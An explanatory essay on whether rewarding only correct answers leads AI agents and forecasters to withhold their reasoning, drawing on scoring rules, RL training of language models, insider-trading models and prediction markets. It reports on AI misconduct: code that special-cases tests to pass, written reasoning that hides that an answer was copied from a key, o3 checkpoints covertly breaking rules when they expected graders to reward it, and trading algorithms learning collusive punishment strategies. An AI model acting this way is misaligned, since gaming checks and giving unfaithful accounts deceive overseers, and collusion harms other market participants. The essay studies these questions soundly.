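# Does rewarding correct answers discourage AI agents from revealing their reasoning?

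## What an outcome reward pays for and what it leaves out

An outcome reward is a payment, grade or training signal that depends only on whether a final answer or result is correct. Forecasting contests pay people this way, and AI developers use the same kind of reward to train language models on mathematics and programming. Much of its appeal is that anyone who has the right answer can apply it. But because it ignores an agent's reasons, an agent who explains nothing can get the same reward as one who explains everything. Whether agents then keep their reasons to themselves is a question for both economics and machine learning.

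A manufacturer might ask two forecasters, each a person or a program, how likely a supplier is to deliver parts by Friday. Both put the chance at 70 per cent. One adds that the trucks left the depot on Tuesday and that the border crossing has been slow, while the other gives only the number. The parts arrive on Friday, and because the manufacturer pays for accuracy, both forecasters get the same fee.

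The manufacturer did not get the same thing from both, though. If a reader starts from even odds, two forecasts of 70 per cent based on separate evidence should together move them to about 84 per cent (multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by themselves gives 49 to 9). If both forecasters looked at the same tracking page, the right figure is still 70. The reader cannot tell from the two numbers alone which case applies. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of explanations on the idea that reasons let a reader spot the evidence two people share and avoid counting it twice.

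The position of the trucks is private information, meaning something relevant that an agent knows and the evaluator or the other agents do not. Disclosure is making it available to them. A rationale states the information and reasoning behind a belief, while the belief itself is here just "70 per cent". Language models usually write out some working before they answer. Researchers call that text the chain of thought, and the evaluator or the other agents may or may not see it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of service agents that talk to users, counts something as disclosed only if an exact stretch of the reply the user sees supports it. Whatever the agent wrote to itself does not count.

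The alternative to an outcome reward is a process reward, which depends on the steps an agent takes or writes to reach its answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as giving denser feedback than a single score at the end.

### Supervisor and agent

In what economists call a principal-agent problem, a principal hands a task to an agent who knows or does things the principal cannot see. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that teams of language-model agents have the same structure. The principal is a supervisor, the person or system that must act on the agents' reports or judge them. Each agent has read material that never entered the supervisor's context window (the limited text a model can take in at once), and the supervisor usually can't see the agent's working.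 This does no harm as long as the agents report truthfully and want what the supervisor wants. The supervisor can't simply ask to see everything, because checking the agents' working takes a lot of effort, which delegation was supposed to save.

A principal may be unable to see an agent's effort or the information the agent holds. Economists call the first problem moral hazard and the second adverse selection. Paying for outcomes is a standard remedy for hidden effort, and Rauba and colleagues give a small example in which an employer cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three; otherwise the find is worth $500. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the employer expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

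The bonus works without anyone watching the miner, but it pays only for gold. A miner who has worked out where the vein runs earns the same $100 whether or not he draws a map, and if other miners are competing for the next bonus, he has a reason to keep the map to himself.

### What a good scoring rule buys

Forecasting has a more refined version of the bonus. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports their true belief. The logarithmic rule is a common one: the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores ln 0.7, or −0.357, if the parts arrive, and ln 0.3, or −1.204, if they don't. (The negative numbers are harmless, since adding a fixed fee makes the payment positive and changes no incentive.)

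Let the forecaster's true belief be 0.7. The expected score from reporting some number q is then

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Reported probability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | −0.632 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 |
| 0.8 | −0.639 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 |

The slope of that expression, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, so reporting the belief honestly is strictly best. But q is the only thing the forecaster supplies, and the expression has no term for the trucks. If writing up the reasons lowers the forecaster's score by 0.05, an honest forecast has an expected value of −0.661 with reasons and −0.611 without them. That reduction is more than twice what the forecaster would lose by reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7.

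Srinivasan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for experts who report one after another, see every earlier report, and earn money according to how much each improves the supervisor's forecast (a market scoring rule). The supervisor has no information of their own, so they copy a truthful expert's number whether or not it comes with reasons. The expert earns the same either way, so if writing an explanation takes any effort, leaving it out is strictly better for them. The supervisor would do better if everyone explained, because later experts could then build on what earlier ones knew, but the expert who writes the explanation gets none of that benefit.

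Whether an expert has a reason to explain an answer depends largely on how much the supervisor trusts the expert. A supervisor who suspected mistakes or lies might barely change their estimate on hearing an unexplained "70 per cent", so an expert rewarded for changing that estimate would have a reason to explain.

### How training on checkable answers works

With language models, the reward changes the agent itself. The best-known published case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought it might have influenced almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 up to then.

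The model writes 16 attempts at each question. A program rewards each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of those with negative scores less likely. Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

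This procedure assigns credit very coarsely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods without a separate model to value each step give every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt the same score. A muddled aside in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Guo and colleagues also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated markers, regardless of what the reasoning contained. Once all 16 attempts comply, this extra reward drops out when the algorithm subtracts the average.

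### The argument for withholding

The worry about outcome rewards comes down to an argument with three premises.

1. The reward depends on the answer alone.
2. Revealing information or reasoning costs the agent something: effort, a rival's gain, or a worse grade.
3. The agent responds to that cost, either by choice or because training selects for behaviour that avoids it.

If all of these hold, the agent withholds.

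The "worse grade" in the second premise seems to conflict with the first premise, because a reward that depended only on the answer could not fall when the agent explained itself. Explaining can lower the grade when a grader who is supposed to judge the answer finds a reason in the explanation to reject it. For example, a programmer might submit code that passes every test, with a comment admitting that the code recognises the tests and returns the expected values. The comment gives the grader a reason to reject the code.

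The second premise looks weakest for a model's chain of thought. The model reaches its answer by writing, so writing nothing would make a correct answer less likely. R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, although it got no reward for length. A forecaster's write-up, by contrast, comes after the thinking is over and adds nothing to the forecast.

The third premise has some direct support. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose between working alone and sending a query, in 67 payoff settings with 45 decisions in each. It switched from working alone to querying around every point where the theory predicted that querying would start to increase its own payoff. The argument depends on this kind of sensitivity to private payoff, although the experiment tested asking for information, and models may behave differently when deciding whether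 to share it.

### Hoarding and neglect

Poor disclosure can have two causes. Hoarding is withholding information because doing so raises the agent's own reward, as when a miner keeps the map in his pocket. Neglect is poor disclosure that arises because the reward doesn't depend on disclosure, and the agent gains nothing by withholding, as when a miner writes notes in a private shorthand because nobody has ever asked to read them.

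The forecaster who skips the write-up to save effort is a borderline case, but this is neglect rather than hoarding. The forecaster gains nothing by keeping the trucks secret and would give the reasons if someone else offered to write them down, whereas a hoarder would refuse. A small payment or a convenient form may be enough to fix neglect, but a hoarder will want at least as much as the secret is worth.

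Most complaints about training on correct answers are that it neglects the reasoning. *FaithRL* (2026) objects that outcome rewards often ignore whether intermediate steps are valid, and proposes a reward for sound ones. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Being hard to read had no obvious benefit for the model, though mixing languages may have helped a little with the problems, since performance fell slightly when Guo and colleagues later added a reward for keeping to one language. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between rewards on the reasoning text that conflict with an open account of what the model is doing and rewards that leave it free to give one, such as a reward for writing in capitals.

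### True answers, legible reasons, faithful reasons

"Disclosing one's reasoning" can mean more than one thing, and an agent may do well by one standard and badly by another. Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24, and the answer key is among its files.

- **A true answer:** the model writes "408".
- **Legible reasons:** it writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408, although it took the number from the key.
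- **Faithful reasons:** it writes that it took 408 from the key.

Legible reasoning is reasoning that a reader can follow and check. Faithful reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, point out that reasoning can have either property without the other. A model may write clear steps that did not produce its answer, or it may depend heavily on steps that are too vague or incomplete for anyone else to use. In their experiments, training on outcomes did not reliably improve either property. An outcome reward gives full marks to all three replies about 408. A process reward would not necessarily do better, because a grader who checks the arithmetic line by line would accept the written multiplication even though it never took place.

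### The trader and the trained model

A trader who learns that a supplier is in trouble and tells no one usually keeps quiet because they believe that once the news is out, the price will move and the profit will be gone.

A trained model can stay silent in the same way without holding any such belief. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the agent need not come to want the reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general claim that a pattern inside a model gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected. If the attempts that left out an awkward admission happened to score better, training makes the omission more likely, even if the model never works out why they scored better.

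An agent that withholds its reasoning in order to earn reward will start explaining once it is told that explanations are rewarded. If withholding is only a habit formed in training, it will continue until further training removes it. But a habit won't lead the agent to look for new ways to withhold, whereas reasoning about its reward might. This is why *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes between motives that produce the same behaviour in training, since they can lead to very different behaviour afterwards.

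Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by training two copies of one model on invented documents. One copy learned that its graders reward a certain coding style while some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. A model acting out of habit should write much the same code in both cases. The researchers used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training, and found that copies of later checkpoints more often chose the style their graders supposedly preferred. They then tested honesty with tasks the model could complete only by covertly breaking a rule. Whether the late checkpoint admitted failure or broke the rule depended heavily on which it believed the grader would reward. This belief made only a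 small difference for the early checkpoint.

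## Why costly information is kept private in markets

Someone who pays for information and then tells everyone earns nothing to cover the cost. The problem is worst in financial markets, where traders make money by knowing something that the price does not yet reflect. Markets are supposed to reward people for finding information and also spread it to anyone who looks at the price, but these two functions conflict.

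### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Suppose it costs $50 to find out how a company's year has gone. If the share price already reflected everything that anyone had found out, a trader could look at the price for free and do as well as the people who paid, so nobody would pay. But then the price would reflect nothing, and the information would be well worth $50. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices must therefore reveal some but not all of what informed traders know, so that those traders can recover their costs.

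Their model has two kinds of trader. An informed trader pays a cost c to learn part of a share's future return. Nobody can learn the rest in advance. An uninformed trader pays nothing and sees only the price, but knows from experience how prices relate to returns. All traders dislike risk to the same degree, a. If a is 0.001 per dollar, a trader would give up about $5 to avoid a gamble with a standard deviation of $100.

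The model also needs noise, which comes from random variation in the number of shares on offer. Uninformed traders can't see this number, so a high price may mean that informed traders have good news or only that few shares are for sale. Without this noise, the paradox returns. If anyone is informed, the price reveals everything they know, and each informed trader would do better to stop paying for information. If nobody is informed, a trader can profit by buying information, as long as it isn't too expensive, so no number of informed traders is stable.

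### How much the price reveals

How much the price reveals depends on the point at which traders are indifferent between being informed and uninformed. Let the unlearnable part of the return have variance 1 and the learnable part have variance n, and let r be the fraction of the learnable variance that the price reveals. An informed trader faces a variance of 1, while an uninformed trader faces 1 + n(1 − r), because the price leaves some of the learnable part uncertain.

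If returns follow a normal distribution and savings earn no interest, the informed trader's expected utility divided by the uninformed trader's is

e^(ac) × √(1 / (1 + n(1 − r))).

Utility in this model is always a negative number, so a ratio above 1 means that the informed traders are worse off. The first factor reflects the cost of the information and the second the benefit of facing less uncertainty. When the ratio is below 1, more traders buy information, which makes the price more revealing and pushes the ratio up. When it is above 1, some of them stop buying. The switching ends when the ratio is exactly 1, and squaring both sides then gives

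e^(2ac) = 1 + n(1 − r),

or, rearranged,

r = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

If n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the trader with an a of 0.001 pays $50 for information. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the price reveals about 89 per cent of what there is to learn. Informed traders earn back their $50 from the other 11 per cent.

| Cost of information, if a = 0.001 | ac | Share revealed, n = 1 | Share revealed, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
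| $50 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| $100 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| $200 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| $300 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

With n = 1, nobody buys information once it costs more than about $347, and the price then reveals nothing. (The formula holds only while some traders are informed and others are not.)

The formula doesn't include the amount of noise. More noise hides informed trading better, which makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it until the price is as revealing as before. If the random supply of shares becomes twice as variable, the proportion of traders who are informed doubles, say from 30 to 60 per cent. As the noise shrinks towards zero, so do the number of informed traders and the amount of trade.

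Grossman and Stiglitz could prove these results only for their example, which assumes a particular form of risk aversion and normal distributions. They offered conjectures for markets in general, and left open whether more informative prices would make people better off.

Informed traders in this model don't hide their information. Each is too small to move the price and buys as much as their caution allows. The information stays partly private because noise keeps the price from fully revealing it, and without that noise nobody would have paid for the information. So the paradox explains why people may not look for information that they can't keep to themselves. Explaining why someone would hold back information they already have requires a model in which that trader is big enough to affect the price.

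### Kyle's insider

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modeled a market in which a single insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of the share's value. A market maker sees only the sum of all the orders and sets the price at the share's expected value given that sum.

Suppose everyone but the insider expects the share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In Kyle's equilibrium, the price rises by half a cent for each share of net buying. The insider learns that the share is worth $110 and has to decide how many shares to buy.

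| Insider's order | Expected price | Expected profit per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 shares | $102.50 | $7.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 shares | $105.00 | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 shares | $107.50 | $2.50 | $3,750 |
| 2,000 shares | $110.00 | $0 | $0 |

The insider earns more by trading less aggressively, because a larger order raises the price of every share in it, including those the insider would have bought anyway. If the share is worth d dollars more than expected and each share bought raises the price by λ dollars, an order of x shares earns (d − λx)x dollars on average. This average profit is highest at x = d/(2λ), where the order moves the price halfway to the true value.

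The market maker knows that the insider trades this way but can't tell the insider's order from the noise traders' orders. In equilibrium the two have the same variance, and the price removes half of the market's prior variance, here from 100 to 50. As in the Grossman–Stiglitz model, extra noise doesn't change how much variance the price removes. If the noise traders double their orders, the insider doubles theirs and earns twice as much.

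On average the insider's profit equals the noise traders' losses, and the market maker breaks even. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in their no-trade theorem that private information earns nothing if everyone is rational, nobody trades for reasons unrelated to information, and everyone knows how the others get their information. An offer to buy would be evidence of good news, so nobody would accept it. People who sell shares because they need the cash fit the description of noise traders well enough, though *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) introduces them as agents whose existence theorists hypothesised.

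Kyle's insider hoards information, revealing less than they could because revealing more would cost them money. But they can't profit without revealing something, and over many rounds of trading they reveal a great deal. As the gaps between rounds shrink towards zero, the information enters the price at a steady rate, and the price reaches $110 by the end of trading. The insider earns twice as much as they would from a single round. Others in the market still never learn why the share is worth $110, because an order can convey only how much the trader thinks the share is worth.

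### Algorithms that learn to trade cautiously

Kyle's insider works out the best order by reasoning about the market maker. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found in simulations that trading algorithms can arrive at similar caution by trial and error. They put two informed traders in a market like Kyle's, each run by a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm whose only reward was its own trading profit. Each period had a new asset, whose value both algorithms knew. The market also had noise traders, a market maker who disliked holding large amounts of the asset, and investors who ignored news and bought when the price fell below its long-run average and sold when it rose above it.

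Each algorithm kept a table of how well every order size had paid in each situation, defined by the asset's current value and its value and price in the previous period. It usually chose the order size with the best record but sometimes picked one at random, which it did less often as time went on. The two algorithms could not communicate. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and ended a run only when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

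Two informed traders have a new reason to hold back, because each one's buying raises the price for the other. Two competitors who ignore this effect each order d/(3λ), in the notation used for Kyle's insider. Two members of a cartel, who maximise their joint profit, each order only d/(4λ). If λ stays the same, the cartel earns an eighth more than the competitors. Dou and colleagues measure how informative a price is by the variance of informed orders relative to the variance of noise orders. Cartel orders are three quarters as large as competitors' orders and have nine sixteenths of the variance, so a complete cartel would make the price 44 per cent less informative by this measure.

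In a market with little noise and many investors who ignored news, the algorithms' profits rose about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, making them about 10 per cent higher than under competition. Simulations with more collusion had less informative prices and greater mispricing.

In that market, the algorithms learned a strategy that resembled a threat. When a price moved more than cautious trading would explain, both traded aggressively in the next period, which lowered profits for both, and then gradually returned to cautious trading. The researchers tested this by adding unexpected noise orders. Orders worth 0.25 per cent of a typical informed order caused no reaction on average, while those worth 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all caused bursts of aggressive trading of similar size. When the researchers removed the previous period's price from the algorithms'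 tables, so that neither could react to it, the extra profit disappeared.

This kind of collusion works only if prices are informative, because each algorithm detects the other's aggressive trading through the price. In a 2024 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues call the result paradoxical because informative prices help the algorithms collude, and their collusion then makes prices less informative.

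When noise was a thousand times larger, prices carried too little information for the threat to work, yet the algorithms still traded cautiously and earned more than competing traders would. This time the cause was a flaw in how they learned. When a large order lost a lot of money through bad luck, the algorithm lowered its estimate of that order's value and rarely tried it again, so the estimate stayed too low. When a large order did well through good luck, the algorithm kept using it until the estimate fell to a realistic level. Large orders are the most exposed to luck, so the algorithms stopped placing them. When one algorithm was forced to trade aggressively for a single period, it made more money at the other's expense, and the other did not react.

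In this second case, each algorithm would have earned more by trading more aggressively. Its caution lowered its own reward, so it doesn't fit the definition of hoarding, and the two profited only because both made the same mistake. The case isn't neglect either, because the reward depended on how aggressively they traded. An agent can apparently learn to reveal less than would serve its own interests, and better incentives alone might not correct that.

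Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because to him it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers deny that there was any agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would if they competed, even though any one of them could gain in the short run by trading harder at the others' expense. The choice of word matters for competition law, but less for whether rewarding profit leads agents to reveal less, because the orders were smaller either way.

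Language models differ greatly from simple lookup tables, though. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) puts language-model agents into a similar market and offers a way to tell strategic restraint from a rule of thumb. If the market becomes deeper, so that it takes a larger order to move the price, traders in equilibrium increase their orders to match, and the measured degree of collusion stays the same whether or not they are colluding. If a trader instead follows a rule of thumb and always places the same order for a given value, the measured degree of collusion changes.

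### A supervisor can ask

A market maker has to guess what the insider knows from the size of an order, whereas a supervisor can ask an agent what it knows and how it found out. But asking helps only if the agent loses little by answering honestly. Kyle's insider would lose the whole $5,000 by answering truthfully and convincingly about the share before placing an order, while a forecaster scored with a proper scoring rule would lose only the time it takes to reply.

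Traders reveal some of their information when they use it, because their trades move the price. An agent that only writes reports can use a finding to get the answer right and still leave it out of what the supervisor reads. If such an agent had a reason to withhold findings, it could hide more than the insider in Kyle's model can.

Whether an AI agent has a reason to keep its reasoning private depends on where its reward comes from. The insider's $5,000 comes from other people, and the insider couldn't make it if they had the same information. A language model training alone on mathematics problems gets the same reward no matter how much the reader of its solution knows, so it gains nothing from anyone's ignorance.

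In the training method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model generates each attempt without access to the others in its group, so what one attempt reveals can't help or hurt the rest. The method is therefore not an exception, even though a correct attempt gets a higher score when the others fail.

The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox doesn't carry over to the lone model either. Working through a problem may reduce the model's reward, for instance if the developer deducts a little for every word. But the paradox also requires someone else who can use the result without doing the work, and whose use of it reduces the reward of whoever did. This kind of training involves no such person. If the model explains itself badly, the market models therefore give no reason to suspect hoarding. Likelier causes are neglect or a grader who marks down answers when the explanation admits something awkward.

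### Where AI agents do compete

The market models apply much better when several agents compete and can read one another's findings. Suppose five agents work on the same question, and a supervisor splits a prize of 100 equally among those who answer correctly. The answer is in an archive that costs 25 to read, and no agent can guess it.

If one agent reads the archive and tells nobody, it earns 75. If it must post what it finds, all five agents answer correctly and get 20 each, so the one that read the archive loses 5 overall. No agent will read the archive under that rule, and the supervisor gets no answer. This is a small example of the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, and it means that forcing competing agents to share everything they find can stop them from gathering information.

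Secrecy also leads to duplicated spending. If agents can keep their findings to themselves, up to four can read the archive without making a loss, since 100 split four ways covers each agent's cost of 25. Together they may spend 100 to learn something that one of them could have learned for 25.

Whether forecasters lose by sharing what they know depends on how they are rewarded. A forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule loses nothing when rivals learn what they know, because the rivals' scores don't affect the payment. If only the best forecaster wins a prize, or if clients choose a forecasting service by rank, sharing a useful fact helps rivals. Under a market scoring rule, a forecaster earns nothing from a fact that others have already used, and those who can report more than once must also consider when to reveal what they know.

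Selling an agent's research also creates a reason to withhold it, even without a contest. Customers can't tell what a finding is worth until they read it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. The company that runs the agent may therefore want to keep the evidence private, and could instruct the agent to give only its conclusions. The agent would then withhold information even if its own training gave it no reason to.

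Agents built on the same model might also hold back without any rivalry, as the algorithms in the noisy market did. Those algorithms' caution raised profits only because they shared a bias. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, warns that the usual argument for trusting markets of fallible traders assumes that the traders' errors are independent, but agents running the same model may make the same errors.

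### What a subsidy changes

In Kyle's market, noise traders unintentionally pay for the insider's information by losing money to the insider. A supervisor who wants information can pay for it deliberately, as in the market scoring rule that Srinivasan and colleagues study. Because the supervisor funds the payments, nobody has to lose money to a better-informed trader.

A subsidy for research makes prices more informative when it lowers the cost of information. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model with n = 1 and a = 0.001, cutting the cost from $200 to $50 raises the share of learnable variance that the price reveals from 51 to 89 per cent. Extra noise also makes research more profitable, because informed traders can win more from uninformed ones, but in both market models it leaves the price exactly as informative as before. Kyle's insider earns more, and in the Grossman–Stiglitz model more traders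 pay to learn the same thing.

With the five agents, the supervisor could offer one agent 25 to read the archive and post what it finds. That agent would end up with 20, the same as the others, and the group would pay for the archive only once. Disclosure would cost the supervisor much more if it waited until one agent had read the archive on its own and could expect to win the whole 100. Posting would cut that agent's prize to 20, so the supervisor would have to offer it at least 80.

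## When paying for accuracy leads forecasters to wait or bluff

A supervisor who pays several forecasters for what they know may pay for the same fact several times. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule avoids this by paying each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast. A forecaster who makes a single forecast under this rule does best by being honest, but one who can forecast again later may do better by saying nothing at first or by saying something false.

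### How the rule pays

The market's sponsor posts an opening forecast, and each forecaster in turn can replace the current forecast with their own. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives the score of the forecast they entered and pays the score of the one they replaced.

In the manufacturer's question about Friday's delivery, the opening forecast is 50 per cent. Alice raises it to 70 per cent, and Bob then raises it to 84 per cent. Rewards follow the logarithmic scoring rule in base 2, so they are measured in bits. A forecaster who moves the forecast from 50 to 100 per cent and is right earns one bit.

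| | Parts arrive | Parts don't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, 50 to 70 per cent | +0.49 | −0.74 |
| Bob, 70 to 84 per cent | +0.26 | −0.91 |
| Sponsor's total payment | 0.75 | −1.64 |

Bob pays exactly what Alice receives for the 70 per cent forecast, so the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last forecasts. In this market the bill can't exceed one bit, however many people take part. The general limit for the logarithmic rule is a scale the sponsor chooses multiplied by the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009, *Gaming Prediction Markets*).

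Alice can't change the score of the forecast she replaces, so if she moves only once, she faces an ordinary proper scoring rule and should report what she believes. But if she will move again after Bob, her first forecast also affects the forecast he leaves for her to correct, and she gains more by correcting a bad forecast than a good one.

Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, give the example of a software release that will come in either March or June. The market forecast is a 50 per cent chance of March, but one forecaster believes the chance is 40 per cent. If she moves first, she expects to earn 0.020 (in natural logarithms). If she waits until a colleague has pushed the forecast up to 70 per cent, she expects to earn 0.192, nearly ten times as much.

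The example assumes that her estimate stays at 40 per cent after she sees her colleague's forecast of 70. A sensible forecaster would wonder what the colleague knew, and might move much closer to 70. So whether she gains by waiting depends on how their evidence combines.

### Two tests and two coins

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) calls pieces of evidence, or signals, substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a cloudy sky and a barometer reading are substitutes, because the barometer adds little once the commuter has seen the clouds. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close.

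"Worth" here means the expected improvement in a decision or a score, so the same signals can be substitutes for one purpose and complements for another. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) prove in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that, under the logarithmic rule, the expected reward for revealing a signal is its conditional mutual information with the outcome. This is how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome, on average, for someone who already knows everything revealed so far.

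Suppose Alice and Bob each test whether a batch of parts is sound. Each test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the market opens at 50 per cent. The uncertainty in a forecast p is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at 50 per cent, 0.72 at 80 per cent and 0.32 at 94 per cent. The first test to come out moves the forecast to 80 per cent or 20 per cent, so it removes 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of uncertainty. The second agrees with the first 68 per cent of the time, which makes the forecast 94 per cent sure one way or the other. Otherwise the two cancel and the forecast returns to 50. The average uncertainty left is 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.54 bits, so the second test removes only 0.18.

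If Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again, they will share 0.46 bits whatever she does, so she does best by leaving Bob as little as possible. She should therefore reveal her result at once, which leaves him 0.18 bits. If she waits, he gets 0.28 and she gets only 0.18.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the coins differ. Whatever Alice tosses, Bob's coin is as likely to match hers as to differ, so her honest forecast is 50 per cent. Bob's is too, for the same reason. They can exchange honest forecasts for as long as they like and the market will stay at 50 per cent, even though they could work out the answer by telling each other what they tossed. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus.

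If Alice wrote "mine was heads" next to her forecast, Bob would know the answer, move the market to certainty and collect the whole bit, while Alice got nothing. The sponsor needs her reason, but the rule pays her only for her forecast, which is of no use to the sponsor. If she expects another turn and thinks Bob might accidentally reveal his toss, keeping hers secret is hoarding in the strict sense.

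If the coins are bent so that each lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the opening forecast is 48 per cent. Alice's honest forecast is then 40 per cent if she has heads and 60 per cent if she has tails, so Bob can work out her coin from her forecast.

| Evidence | Alice earns if she reveals at once | Alice earns if she waits for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Two 80 per cent tests | 0.28 bits | 0.18 bits |
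| Two bent coins | 0.03 bits | 0.97 bits |

With the coins, almost all the money goes to whoever completes the pair.

### Everyone rushes or everyone delays

Chen and Waggoner prove that these two patterns hold for any number of traders. They assume that the traders take turns in a known order, start out agreeing on how likely each combination of evidence and outcome is, and care only about their expected payment.

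- **Substitutes:** if the signals are strict, strong substitutes, everyone rushes in every equilibrium. Each trader reports truthfully before the next newcomer gets a first turn.
- **Complements:** if the signals are strict, strong complements, everyone delays in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each trader reveals nothing until the trader who is due to finish just before them has taken a final turn.

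(An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. A perfect Bayesian one also requires each strategy to make sense at every point in the game, which rules out empty threats.)

"Strict" means that a signal's value falls or rises as other evidence comes out, rather than staying level. "Strong" means that this holds even when the others have revealed only part of their evidence or a blurred version of it. The strong condition matters because traders can reveal only part of what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the result of one public coin toss, each also holds one private coin, and the market covers both the public coin and the private pair. Alice will want to report the public coin at once and withhold the private one.

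Both theorems also require signals to be distinguishable, meaning that different evidence always leads to different probabilities. Otherwise a trader can't tell from a forecast what evidence the forecaster saw. The fair coins fall far short of this requirement. Even the bent coins don't strictly meet it, since two heads and two tails both give a certain "no", but the payoffs in the table still hold because they were calculated directly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) points out that inferring other people's evidence from their trades is a basic human skill, and that AI agents may not have learned it in training.

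The proof for substitutes works backwards from the last turn. A trader on their last turn can't gain anything later by misleading others, so they tell the truth. If a trader has one more turn after this one, waiting would earn them only what their evidence is worth by then. With substitutes, that is less than it is worth now, so they should use it now. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. With complements, the evidence gains value while the trader waits.

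Conversely, if signals are not strong substitutes, there is an order of turns in which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has everyone rushing. Likewise, if they are not strong complements, there is an order in which no such equilibrium has everyone delaying. Chen and Waggoner show that for some evidence, no scoring rule a sponsor could pick would make the signals substitutes.

Everyone tells the truth on their last turn, so under either theorem the closing forecast reflects everything the traders know, even if they revealed it late. A manufacturer who closes the market on Thursday night and acts on Friday loses nothing by the delay, but one who checks the forecast on Tuesday to decide whether to order from someone else may see a number that no trader has updated. The problem is worse when there is no last turn. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues find that when signals are independent of one another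 and trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

Chen and Waggoner extend this reasoning beyond prediction markets to contests in which entrants take turns improving a shared machine-learning model and are paid for how much they reduce its error, and to question-and-answer forums where each person may answer once but chooses when.

### Which kind of evidence forecasters have

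Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues use a simpler distinction that is easier to check. Immediate honesty is the only equilibrium when signals are independent given the outcome. For example, suppose customers who bought from the same batch each find out whether their own product breaks. A bad batch makes every breakage more likely, but once the quality of the batch is fixed, whether one product breaks has no bearing on whether another does. Honest betting is not an equilibrium if the signals are instead independent outright, as votes roughly are in an election that they decide.

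Kong and Schoenebeck show that when signals are independent given the outcome, as in the first case, forecasters whose probabilities have converged have also pooled nearly everything they know. Agreement between the two inspectors, unlike agreement between the two coin-tossers, is therefore a good sign that they have little left to share.

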